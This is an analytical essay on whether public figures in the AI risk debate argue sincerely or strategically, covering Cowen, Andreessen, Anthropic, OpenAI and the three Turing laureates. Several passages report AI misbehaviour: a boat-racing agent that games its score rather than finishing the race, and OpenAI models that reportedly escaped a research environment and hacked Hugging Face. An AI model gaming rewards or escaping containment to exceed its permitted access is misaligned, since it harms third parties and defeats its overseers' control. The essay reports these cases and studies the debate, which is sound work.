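A commenter on Zvi's blog thought that both men, especially Andreessen, were more likely "doing normal motivated reasoning" and had settled on their conclusion long before they looked at the arguments in detail. This would explain why both apply uneven standards. Cowen writes that no one can foresee the longer-term effects of AI, yet he expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably. Andreessen demands a testable hypothesis from people who predict disaster, but says there is "no question" that AI will make the world much safer. Someone who discounts unwelcome evidence would behave like this, but so would someone with an honest and very strong prior that new technology turns out well. As the proof about equivalent priors showed, we may not be able to tell which they are from how they react to news.

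Another reader explained Andreessen's views by his business. A reputation as a thinker attracts start-up founders, and the investors whose money he manages might worry about their returns if he argued for regulation. Disconnect, a blog critical of the technology industry, argued more harshly that Andreessen, a leading promoter of cryptocurrency, needed a new story after that market collapsed. He certainly has a financial interest in AI, and his essay says that he and his firm are thrilled to back as many AI engineers as they can. But an investor who sincerely expected AI to save the world would also fund it and praise it. The explanation also doesn't extend to Cowen, who is a professor and has no venture fund.

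A third suggestion, which its author called having "Strauss's cake", concerned Cowen alone. The name refers to Leo Strauss, a philosopher who believed that great writers hid their real teaching in their books. On this reading, Cowen wanted to draw attention to AI risk and push people worried about it to make better arguments, while keeping his influence by not sounding like one of them. His question about car dealers would then be covert advice. Mowshowitz replied that Cowen might well try this, but that the plan would be too clever to work and the advice often made no sense. He added that Cowen says some of these things more directly in person, where they are far more helpful. Cowen has little need to hide his advice if he is willing to give it openly.

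The remaining possibility is that both men believed what they wrote. Andreessen did have a political purpose. He told interviewer Ben Thompson that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington" (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). That explains the essay's timing and perhaps its forceful tone, but people also publish sincere opinions when lawmakers begin to take an interest.

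In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, Andreessen recalls that for the first fifteen or twenty years of his career he faced a "wall of skepticism" from outsiders about whether anything he worked on would matter. After hearing doubts about the internet for that long and then being proved right, he could easily have come to distrust gloomy outsiders in general. The lesson may not apply to AI, because those sceptics thought his technology unimportant, while the people who fear AI think it enormously important. But people don't always account for such differences when they rely on intuitions formed over decades.

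### Mood affiliation

Mowshowitz accuses Cowen of something close to what Cowen himself calls "mood affiliation". In the 2011 Marginal Revolution post *The fallacy of mood affiliation*, Cowen describes people who start by "choosing a mood or attitude", such as optimism or pessimism, then collect views that match it and justify those views by the mood. One of his examples is people who see that air and water are getting cleaner and so dismiss well-founded accounts of particular environmental problems. They have "an urgent feeling" that any pessimistic view needs an answer.

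Mood affiliation and the dial strategy would produce much the same essays. The strategist leaves out the exception for extinction despite knowing it is sound, while someone influenced by mood affiliation cannot see the exception, or finds it irritating and unconvincing.

A writer for Econlib calls Cowen's idea sound and important but thinks its name and definition are faulty, because the first three of his four examples don't fit. The people in the environmental example do seem to start from a correct observation about air and water rather than a mood. Bryan Caplan, an economist who lunches with Cowen, recognised himself in that example. In *An Urgent Defense of Optimism*, on his blog Bet On It, he admits that he often feels the urge to counter pessimism, but argues that if the environment really has improved a great deal, that should be the main point. In *The Meaning of Mood* he adds that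 Cowen "misses half the story", because a mood can be a symptom of an error as well as its cause. For instance, panic about a small danger may show that somebody has misjudged its size.

One sign of mood affiliation is that a person's answers to separate questions all lean the same way, as Andreessen's do. If each of the four fears he rejects had a 70% chance of being mistaken, and the four were independent, there would be only about a 24% chance that all of them were mistaken (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Someone who confidently rejects them all must be relying on very strong evidence about each, or on something that connects them. Andreessen could fairly reply that his theory of how markets spread the benefits of technology explains why the fears about both jobs and inequality are mistaken, but the theory has no bearing on whether an AI could have goals of its own.

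Cowen's answers are more mixed. In the same essay that recommends going ahead with AI development, he expects a lot of bad disruption in absolute terms and thinks American dominance may soon end. Even if optimism shapes his opinions, it does not determine all of them.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Mowshowitz's theory assumes that the arguments are too weak for such able people to believe. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had already argued against Cowen's March essay in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is too uncertain for anyone to predict anything about it.

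Alexander tried three ways to strengthen Cowen's argument. He tested them by imagining that astronomers had spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

The first version uses a *base rate*, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases. Humanity has survived every invention so far, so without strong evidence to the contrary we should expect to survive this one. But nobody has a base rate for giant starships, and Alexander thinks nobody has one for machines cleverer than people. Someone could argue that the risk is near zero because none of about a hundred major inventions has wiped out humanity, or that it is near 100% because a more intelligent species has succeeded its ancestor about a dozen times and the ancestor was wiped out each time.

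In the second version, extinction is one of many equally likely outcomes, so if there are a hundred, its probability is 1%. The aliens might be scientists, traders or missionaries, or long dead, and anyone who invents more such stories can make the estimated danger as low as they like. In the third version, whatever nobody has proved has no chance of happening. Alexander compares this to doctors early in the Covid pandemic who said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, as if that were evidence that it didn't. He put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33%, and complained that Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean almost any probability.

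Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty is open to a similar objection. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Applied to the starship, the rule would give a 50% chance each to the aliens being scientists, traders and missionaries, which adds up to 150%. Someone who knows nothing must decide how to divide up the possibilities before assigning probabilities, and that supports Cowen's suspicion of precise forecasts.

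The best defence of Cowen comes from a part of his essay that Alexander does not quote. Cowen imagines being asked whether he would board a plane with no idea whether it could land. He answers that there is no "ongoing stasis" to choose instead. He argues that the long calm is ending anyway, with war in Ukraine and a threat to Taiwan, and that international cooperation on AI is not available. In his view, society faces radical uncertainty whether or not it builds AI, so it should ask whether it gets anything in return.

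Suppose, for example, that going ahead with AI carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, which is appalling compared with perfect safety. But suppose a country that held back would still face an 8% chance, from war, pandemics or AI that others built. Holding back would then reduce the danger by only two percentage points, and the country would give up all the benefits of AI, including its help against the other dangers. This argument is respectable and does not commit the fallacy.

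Cowen's argument works only if a country that held back would still face a high risk. If that country would face a 2% chance, caution would reduce the danger by eight points, and radical agnosticism gives no reason to prefer the higher risk. Cowen is not agnostic here, since he is confident that no agreement with China is possible and that delay would bring a "more Chinese" version of the problem. He also says little about slowing development without halting it. A commenter under *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* objected that Cowen uses the unpredictability of long-term effects to dismiss technical arguments about immediate ones, although an engineer can say that a reactor design might melt down without knowing the future of nuclear power. Cowen could answer that engineers understand reactors much better than anyone understands superintelligence.

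Cowen's argument therefore has gaps, but an intelligent person could honestly overlook or dispute them. One of Mowshowitz's readers shared Cowen's premise but not his enthusiasm. This reader thought people forecast so badly that both doom and utopia were fantasies, and that the world would stay much as it was. Since someone with no wish to cheer for progress can reach the same agnosticism, there is less need for a hidden strategy to explain Cowen's.

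### Consistency across issues

People who sincerely hold a general principle should apply it to other subjects, especially when doing so is against their interests. If Cowen and Andreessen believe in a single dial of progress, they should want it turned up everywhere, so we can test whether they believe in it by looking at their opinions on other subjects.

Andreessen is a well-known critic of nimbyism, which means supporting new building except near one's own home, and in 2020 he published an essay urging Americans to build. In 2022 Atherton, the California town where he lives, considered allowing blocks of flats. In an email to the town reviewed by Fortune (2022), Andreessen and his wife, Laura Arrillaga-Andreessen, expressed their "IMMENSE objection" and said the zoning changes would "MASSIVELY decrease our home values". He did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. According to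 Reason's *Marc Andreessen's High-Tech Fix for the Housing Crisis*, the vast majority of neighbours who sent comments also objected, and the town dropped the plan.

The letter is evidence against Andreessen believing in a single dial, since someone who thought every restriction helped to ruin civilisation would presumably not have asked for one. It also suggests that his financial interest can outweigh his declared principles, which gives some support to the investor reading. But one letter about housing is weak evidence about an essay on AI, because many people sincerely hold a principle and still make an exception where they live. In Bloomberg Opinion's *Marc Andreessen’s Housing NIMBYism Is Losing Ground* (2022), the journalist Virginia Postrel accuses him of hypocrisy, but she notes that the letter is in the first person singular and doesn't sound like him, and says his wife seems to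 have written it.

Cowen's record also fits the theory poorly. If he thought the public could register only support or opposition, he would support immigration without qualification, since many economists regard it as a major source of growth. A commenter on Mowshowitz's essay pointed out that Cowen tends towards nuance on immigration. One example is his Marginal Revolution post "Practical gradualism vs. moral absolutism, for immigration and revolution", written in response to his co-blogger. He also announced his support for alignment work in the same essay in which he told readers to go ahead with AI. If he were following the dial strategy, he would have kept that support quiet.

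Mowshowitz answered the point about immigration by saying that Cowen rightly expects talk of going too far to cause a backlash against both immigration and progress generally. He wrote that the theory doesn't rule out all nuance. This may be true, but it makes the theory less informative. If Cowen's lack of nuance on AI is a sign of the strategy, and his nuance on immigration is compatible with it, his public writing can hardly count against the theory.

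### Whether the theory can be refuted

A denial from Cowen would be only weak evidence against the theory, because someone following the strategy would also have reason to deny it. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Cowen is and isn't following the strategy. If a person following it would deny it perhaps 95% of the time, and a person not following it always would, then by Bayes' rule a denial should lower the observer's probability from 50% to only about 49%. An admission would be nearly conclusive, since a person not following the strategy would have no reason to make one.

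One reader suggested that Cowen might already have confirmed the theory to Mowshowitz in private, in which case Mowshowitz would be unable to say so, and his silence would be consistent with the theory. Another had asked people who seemed to treat an issue as a single dial whether they were doing so deliberately, and none had admitted it. This could mean that they were keeping up the strategy or that they didn't have one.

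Evidence other than Cowen's word could still refute the theory. Without his private letters, his remarks to different audiences are some guide, and they are consistent. He was sceptical of AI risk even when speaking to effective altruists at St Andrews, who were as ready to discuss it carefully as any audience he was likely to meet, though he may have expected a transcript to appear. He also told the magazine The Point, in an interview that The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes, that he had "never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world".

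Sincere disposition is the better explanation for Cowen's position. He probably believes that the public hears only blunt messages, and that belief may affect which opinions he stresses in a newspaper column, but there is little sign that he is hiding a different view of the danger. Andreessen is harder to judge, because his financial interest, his long experience of sceptics and an ordinary optimistic mood would each have led him to write much the same essay.

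### What they have said since 2023

Cowen's later remarks fit poorly with the view that he is a cheerleader. In a Dwarkesh Podcast interview at the 2024 Progress Conference, a gathering of people who want faster technological and economic advance, he explained why he did not expect AI to produce explosive economic growth. Someone who chose his words to turn up the dial would have had good reason to promise that audience a boom. Andreessen, by contrast, had written in his essay that AI might cause the greatest and most sustained boom in history.

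Cowen's position seems to have stayed much the same. In March 2023 he called AI a transformational advance whose effects nobody could foresee, and a year and a half later he still resisted the most dramatic forecasts, this time the hopeful ones. These views are consistent, because AI could upend society even if other bottlenecks hold back growth. His scepticism about explosive growth also suggests that he distrusts grand predictions in general, and not just as a way to dismiss predictions of doom.

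In June 2023 Andreessen expanded on the essay in a conversation with a colleague, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*. His firm, a16z, released the recording again on 5 January 2026, with a description that presented fears of existential catastrophe as misplaced. AI systems had become far more capable in the meantime, but the argument was the same. The strategic and investor readings predict this, because the firm still had AI companies to back and regulation to oppose. But Andreessen would also have had no reason to revise the argument if he sincerely believes that AI cannot have goals because it isn't alive, since greater capability would not change that.

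## The charge that people warn about AI, or dismiss the warnings, for gain

Some of Andreessen's readers attributed his optimism about AI to his investments, and he had already explained his opponents' fears in much the same way. People who warn about AI are accused of advertising the product and of inviting rules that keep rivals out, while people who dismiss the warnings are accused of wanting to escape regulation. All three accusations allege a material interest, and the accusers usually mean that people frame the issue strategically to serve it.

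### Advertising and regulatory capture

The advertising charge is that executives who talk about extinction make their companies look more valuable, because a system able to destroy humanity must be very powerful, and a very powerful system must be worth a lot of money. Warnings may do this even better than promises of utopia, because listeners are more likely to believe a worried engineer. Andreessen suspects that people who build AI and also warn about it are boasting. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer's remorse over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin."

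Some people in the AI industry object to the warnings, though they should welcome them if fear sold AI. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that the investor Gavin Baker blamed Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, for feeding the public's dislike of AI, and worried that this dislike was making business difficult. In the November 2026 elections, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Warnings might still impress investors and corporate customers while putting off everybody else, but a company that used fear only to sell would do better to warn its investors privately while reassuring voters.

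*Regulatory capture* happens when a company or industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Rules that cost every company about the same can favour large ones. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a developer with revenue of $5 billion spends 0.1% of it, and a start-up with revenue of $10 million spends half. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, a 2026 opinion piece, makes this charge against Amodei, arguing that given his stake in the business, "it's only fair to have a modicum of skepticism about his motivations".

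### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle explained how some people can support a rule for moral reasons while others support it for commercial ones. In the 1970s he reviewed proposed regulations for the US government, expecting to teach the regulators some economics. Yandle (1983) recalls in *Bootleggers and Baptists* that many of them already knew it. He was more surprised that companies sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of a costly rule.

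Yandle's model is named after laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support the laws because their legal competitors have to close. Both groups gain, and regulators are content because the law is easy to administer. Yandle thought such alliances worked best when the public was worried about something and the "solution" also moved money from one group to another. The model doesn't require the two groups to conspire, or the Baptists to be insincere or wrong about drink. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called his theory "perhaps novel but crude".

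Andreessen moves the story to Prohibition in the 1920s and applies it to AI. His Baptists sincerely believe in the danger. His bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if the government approved a few AI companies and shut out start-ups and open-source rivals. In Yandle's model both groups get what they want, but Andreessen thinks only the bootleggers do. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Its supporters presented it as a cure for banks that were "too big to fail", and the same banks are now much larger.

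Andreessen also stretches the word "bootlegger" to cover anyone who receives a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic". Alan Jacobs, in his notes on the essay, followed one of the links Andreessen gave for this claim and found Stanford researchers who had studied the benefits of AI as well as its dangers. Any investor whose income depends on AI would also be a bootlegger under Andreessen's rule. And many people take a job in AI safety because they are already worried about AI, so the pay isn't what first made them worried.

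The comparison is also imperfect because a bootlegger profits by ignoring the law that shuts down his competitors, whereas Anthropic would have to obey the rules it asks for. Yandle mentions a closer parallel in passing. In the thirteenth century, London's weavers obtained a clause in Magna Carta that made all cloth in the realm conform to the London standard. A large AI company might likewise believe in its safety procedures and also gain if the law made everyone adopt them.

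### The mirror charge

Yandle's model applies equally to people who want fewer rules. Someone who opposes AI regulation on principle, perhaps because she distrusts government, can end up allied with investors who don't want to pay for safety tests. Those investors gain if the public thinks the danger is small.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made this charge in a talk in Berkeley. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. He accuses many people of motivated reasoning, saying they "desperately want to believe" the shapes are only a pile of clothes. He also says some are spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public that AI is just a tool. That is closer to an accusation of strategic framing, though people also spend money to spread what they sincerely believe.

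Critics sometimes compare AI companies that play down risk to tobacco companies. Unlike the harm from smoking, though, the degree of danger from AI is disputed among experts, so an executive who dismisses it may simply find the sceptical experts more convincing.

### David Sacks and Anthropic

Clark's talk provoked the best-known accusation of regulatory capture in the AI debate. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", responded on 14 October 2025, the day after Clark published the talk. According to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025), Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

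Parts of the talk fit the charges. Clark says he is "deeply afraid" shortly after praising his company's latest model as "excellent at coding". He also says that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take as a plan to exploit fear. But his requests are mild. He wants AI companies to listen to labour groups and religious leaders, and he wants the public to force companies, including his own, to publish data on jobs, mental health and badly behaved AI systems. It is hard to see how such rules would keep out a start-up, and he does not ask for licences or a pause.

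In The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark calls the attack "perplexing" and says that Anthropic is "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. A week later, Amodei (2025) replied at more length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, defending the company's support for SB 53, a Californian law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so "damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us". He said he would prefer one national standard, but had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws because it offered nothing in their place. The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes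 to 1.

The quarrel resumed in August 2026 on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Baker said he had heard from several people that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense".

Amodei replied to Baker on social media that regulation can either concentrate power or restrain the powerful, depending on its content. He thinks AI concentrates power regardless of the law, because training and running the best systems takes so much computing power. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, he blames the public's hostility on a decades-old "crisis of trust" and doubts that a "glitzy marketing campaign" would end it.

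Sacks responded by likening an AI regulator to the offices that issue American driving licences. He said it would create long queues for approval and handicap the United States against China. He wrote that Amodei thought the most advanced AI too powerful to distribute, whereas Sacks and his allies thought it "too powerful to centralize". The two men therefore disagree about whether rules would leave AI in fewer hands or more, and a person with no shares in any AI company could take either side. Settling that question might change either man's mind about regulation.

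### Rival campaign groups

Both camps spent heavily on the 2026 US elections through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they stay independent of the candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes the two main networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit, on condition that it did not spend the money on elections.

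Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. He came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. As public anger about data centres and jobs grew, the networks cut back. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest outlay in such a race was $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost.

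According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), AI safety groups and populist critics of the industry spent $44.4 million, more than the $27.9 million spent by groups that favour light regulation. These sums show how much the donors care about the outcome, but not their reasons for caring.

### Private words and public words

Private papers offer a better test, and Musk v. OpenAI produced many. Elon Musk put $38 million into OpenAI when it was a young non-profit. He later sued its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Brockman, accusing them of betraying its purpose by turning it into a moneymaking venture. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, so it never reached the central questions of his case (Michigan Public, 2026). By then the emails, diary entries and text messages were public.

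The early emails give little support to the idea that OpenAI's founders invented their fears. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That May he emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email is consistent with his public warning, but Altman wanted Musk's support and knew that Musk feared AI, so he had a reason to express such views in private too.

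Another email shows a founder choosing what to say in public for its effect. OpenAI had promised to share its research. In January 2016 its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told the other founders that they should become less open as they got closer to building AI, because an unscrupulous group might use their work to build something unsafe. He wrote that sharing everything was still the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment. He seems to have sincerely believed in the danger while treating openness as a strategy.

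A diary is better evidence than an email because its author isn't trying to persuade anyone. In November 2017, Brockman wrote in his journal that OpenAI could not credibly claim to be committed to being a non-profit if it planned to become a benefit corporation (a profit-making company with a public purpose) months later. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* calls this entry the most damaging evidence against the company. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk himself had pushed for a profit-making arm in 2017, provided he controlled it.

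In these documents, people's private and public statements differ about openness and money, but not about whether AI is dangerous. The documents come from one company, and lawyers chose which ones to show the court. Nobody has made Sacks's or Andreessen's private papers public in the same way, so the charge that people dismiss the warnings for gain has not been tested against such evidence.

### Warnings from before there was a product

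If people gave the same warnings when they had nothing to sell, their present income cannot have created the belief. Clark and Amodei did so in December 2016, when both worked at OpenAI, then a non-profit with no commercial product. They published a post about an AI system they had trained to play a boat-racing game. The system learned to circle the same targets endlessly, crashing and catching fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race. Clark recalls Amodei saying that he loved the boat because "it explains the safety problem".

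This weakens the charge that they made up the danger to sell Claude, but it doesn't explain why they talk about it now. Anyone who expected AI to become very powerful had a reason both to worry about it and to start an AI company. Self-interest may also have affected how strongly they warn. Over nine years, Clark went from discussing a boat in a video game to describing AI as a "real and mysterious creature", while his employer became one of the largest companies in the field. He attributes the change to a decade of seeing new abilities emerge as computing power grew, which is an explanation based on information rather than self-interest.

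The test cannot be applied to Andreessen. He has built or financed technology companies throughout his career, so there was no earlier period when he praised technology and had nothing to gain.

### Costs borne

A *costly signal* is an act that someone would be unlikely to choose unless they meant what they said. Its strength as evidence depends on how often an insincere person would do the same. Suppose a company that truly fears AI would hold back a risky model 60% of the time, and a company that cares only about profit would do so 20% of the time. Holding one back then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of sincerity. If it also brings good publicity, so that the profit-seeking company would do it 50% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the act is almost no evidence of sincerity.

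The test fails for OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019, because sincere worry and a desire for publicity could both have led to the same decision. The company withheld the full version of this language model for several months, saying it feared misuse. The delay did the company little harm and brought it a great deal of attention, a few weeks before it announced a profit-making arm.

Anthropic has sacrificed more. Amodei says it gave up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. During a dispute with the Pentagon in 2026, the Trump administration labelled it a "supply chain risk", and Fortune (2026) reports that the defence secretary called Amodei "an ideological lunatic". A company interested only in winning over regulators would be unlikely to have sought that fight. But refusing Chinese customers also denies help to future competitors, and a reputation for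 principle can attract other customers. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $7 billion in October 2025 to a reported $65 billion in August 2026.

OpenAI also accepted a delay in 2026. In July, some of its models escaped from a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. Such a delay sets a company back against its competitors, though fear of lawsuits could also have led OpenAI to pause.

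Sacrifices are clearer evidence of sincerity when an individual makes them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. Few people would accept such a loss for publicity, so his refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere, though not that his former employers were. Optimists can seldom show their sincerity in this way, because people who believe in AI and people who only want profit would both invest in it.

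### Lobbying and stated views

If the capture charge is right, Anthropic should lobby for rules that fall hardest on smaller rivals. Amodei says in his August 2026 post that it tries to do the opposite. Besides the exemption in SB 53, he cites Anthropic's support for federal tests that would be stricter for the most advanced models. He also supports a proposal to control the pace of the very best models while leaving those catching up unconstrained.

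These proposals count against a simple version of the charge, but large developers could still benefit from the rules. Supporters of a law may accept an exemption to get it passed, and the exemption protects only the smallest companies. If SB 53 cost every covered developer $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company just above the threshold, but less than 0.01% for one with revenue of $65 billion. Amodei also favours tests for powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and which compete with Anthropic's paid service.

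Anthropic's position on China fits both explanations too. Anthropic calls for strict controls on chip exports in its response to the administration's AI plan. These controls would slow the Chinese government, which Amodei fears, and also hold back Chinese competitors. In January 2026, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The journalist Derek Thompson asked Clark why private companies should build AI at all if that comparison holds. Clark replied that AI is like a factory that makes cars, scooters and nuclear weapons at once, and that society has to work out how to govern it.

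Andreessen thinks that people who say they fear AI but build it anyway cannot mean what they say, and he advises readers to "watch their actions, not their words". But someone who believes that AI will be built regardless can sincerely want careful people to build it first, an argument Altman made to Musk in 2015. That belief is also very convenient for anyone who wants to build AI, so it may come from motivated reasoning.

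OpenAI's record is harder to reconcile. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. Two years later Brockman and some of the company's investors financed Leading the Future. The two men may disagree, or Altman's views may have changed, but the funding is still some reason to give the company's earlier request less weight. Andreessen's lobbying, by contrast, matches what he has always said. It also matches his firm's interests, so we cannot tell from his consistency whether he acts from belief or for gain.

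### Testing messages on an audience

Campaigners for caution also choose their words for effect. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes two rounds of tests run in July and August 2026 to find the most persuasive case for AI safety rules. Groups of conservative and liberal men and women listened to messages and turned a dial to show how they were reacting to each part.

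In the first round, participants heard a script that cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, which most participants had not heard of. Many were horrified, and the danger now seemed real rather than conjectural. Engagious also dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, because users did not think it was making *them* dumber. The replacement claim, that AI is dehumanising, scored much better.

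The results are suggestive at best. Engagious gives no figures, and it changed several things between the rounds, so the incident may not fully explain the results. It also tested an optimistic script that promised, among other things, an "infinitely patient tutor", the phrase in Andreessen's essay. Participants didn't believe it, but Engagious itself says the script contained many weak arguments.

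The results bear on the charge that warnings about AI are advertising. Warnings from chief executives did not sway conservatives, so such warnings are a poor way to impress at least half of this audience.

Choosing a message in this way is strategic framing, but it doesn't make the campaigners insincere. A doctor whose patients ignore statistics about smoking may show them a picture of a diseased lung, and she believes in both. The Hugging Face incident was arguably also better evidence than the opinions of three executives. The recommended order of topics is more questionable. Campaigners who follow the script begin with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then use the credibility they gain to introduce catastrophe. Some campaigners care about all of these. But if a campaigner would want the same rules even if AI threatened nobody's job, listeners who hear mostly about jobs will misunderstand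 why she wants them.

### Accusations that fit anyone

Most people on both sides are probably sincere. Many people with no money at stake hold each position, and although the Musk trial exposed a good deal of private calculation, it did not show that anyone was faking their fear of AI. Still, people who work at AI companies have an incentive to believe that their work matters enormously, for good or ill.

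An accusation of bad motives is also very easy to make. A company that warns about AI can be accused of advertising, and one that says nothing can be accused of hiding the danger. If a company asks for rules, critics can say it wants to shut out rivals, and if it opposes them, they can call it greedy. Company researchers have salaries to protect, and researchers at safety charities depend on grants. If an accuser would have drawn the same conclusion whatever the person did, the person's conduct does not support the accusation.

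Ignoring people because they may gain from their views can also mean losing a lot of information. AI companies pay many of the people who know most about how the systems work, and safety charities pay many of those who have thought longest about how the systems could go wrong. It is more reasonable to distrust a particular person who has a record of deceiving others, and even then only on claims that rest on his word. Sacks's prediction that rules will damage start-ups and Amodei's that rules can spare them don't rest on either man's word, because anyone can look at what happens to start-ups in California under SB 53.

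## Hinton, Bengio and LeCun: the same field, opposite conclusions

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio became publicly alarmed about AI, but LeCun did not. Ignorance is unlikely to explain their disagreement, because all three know the field about as well as anyone does and watched the same systems appear. Hinton has since left Google and LeCun has left Meta, so we can also check whether their opinions changed when they left.

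### What they said before and after 2023

In January 2016 a journalist asked Bengio whether people should worry about how quickly AI was advancing. He replied that some people were "grossly overestimating" the progress so far (Knight, 2016, *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*). Asked whether researchers might accidentally "unleash the demon", in Elon Musk's phrase, he said that nobody had suddenly found a magical recipe. Machines improved themselves very slowly and only in narrow ways, he said, and they were "still so stupid". He worried more about misuse, such as military applications and manipulative advertising. He also thought machines were still far from understanding language, which would require them to read a paragraph and answer any question about it about as well as a person could.

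Bengio was open to the subject. A doctoral student in his lab, commenting on *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, an online post about that interview, wrote that Bengio "has moved on this issue". In January 2017 Bengio attended the conference that produced the Asilomar principles for beneficial AI, and he gave his impressions of it to Conn (2017) in *Yoshua Bengio Interview*. But he still thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away.

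ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and came close to passing his test. Bengio described his reaction in an August 2023 essay on his website, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He first looked for the chatbot's failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language had impressed him. When OpenAI released GPT-4, he saw clear progress in reasoning, which probably came from more computing power and data rather than a new principle. He now expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence, and he signed the open letter calling for a pause.

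Hinton also changed his forecast. He had thought that AI cleverer than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" (quoted in The MilSource, *Why did Geoffrey Hinton, aka the “Godfather of AI,” leave Google?*, 2023). Using ChatGPT unsettled him, according to The New Yorker's profile *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2023). He came to believe that digital minds have a built-in advantage over brains. As Bengio summarises the argument in his essay, copies of a program can share what they have learned at enormous speed, while human speech carries about 39 bits per second, so a machine that learned by the same principles as a person would soon overtake people.

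Hinton was still alarmed in November 2026. He told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity, but that people could still do a lot to prevent it. The same month, *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton* (Booth, 2026) reported his view that humans might turn out to have been better off without AI.

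LeCun's position has hardly moved. In 2019 he promoted an article he had co-written that told readers not to fear the Terminator. While at Meta he told the BBC that fears of an AI takeover were "preposterously ridiculous" and "a projection of human nature on machines" (People Matters, *Meta loses AI godfather Yann LeCun*). By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. When Forlini (2026) asked him about such incidents for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he said he had "zero concerns" about them and blamed badly designed test environments.

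Bengio writes in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". In January 2026 he told Sharon Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because his own research had persuaded him that AI without hidden goals was possible. Eight months later he warned that humanity was "losing control". The two statements are compatible because he thinks a remedy exists but that the leading companies are not using it.

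LeCun expects progress to be gradual, so a sudden leap in ability would count against his view. So would an AI that escaped from a well-built test environment to pursue something nobody had asked for. These tests are inferred from his arguments, and he might not accept them.

### Bengio's account of his own motives

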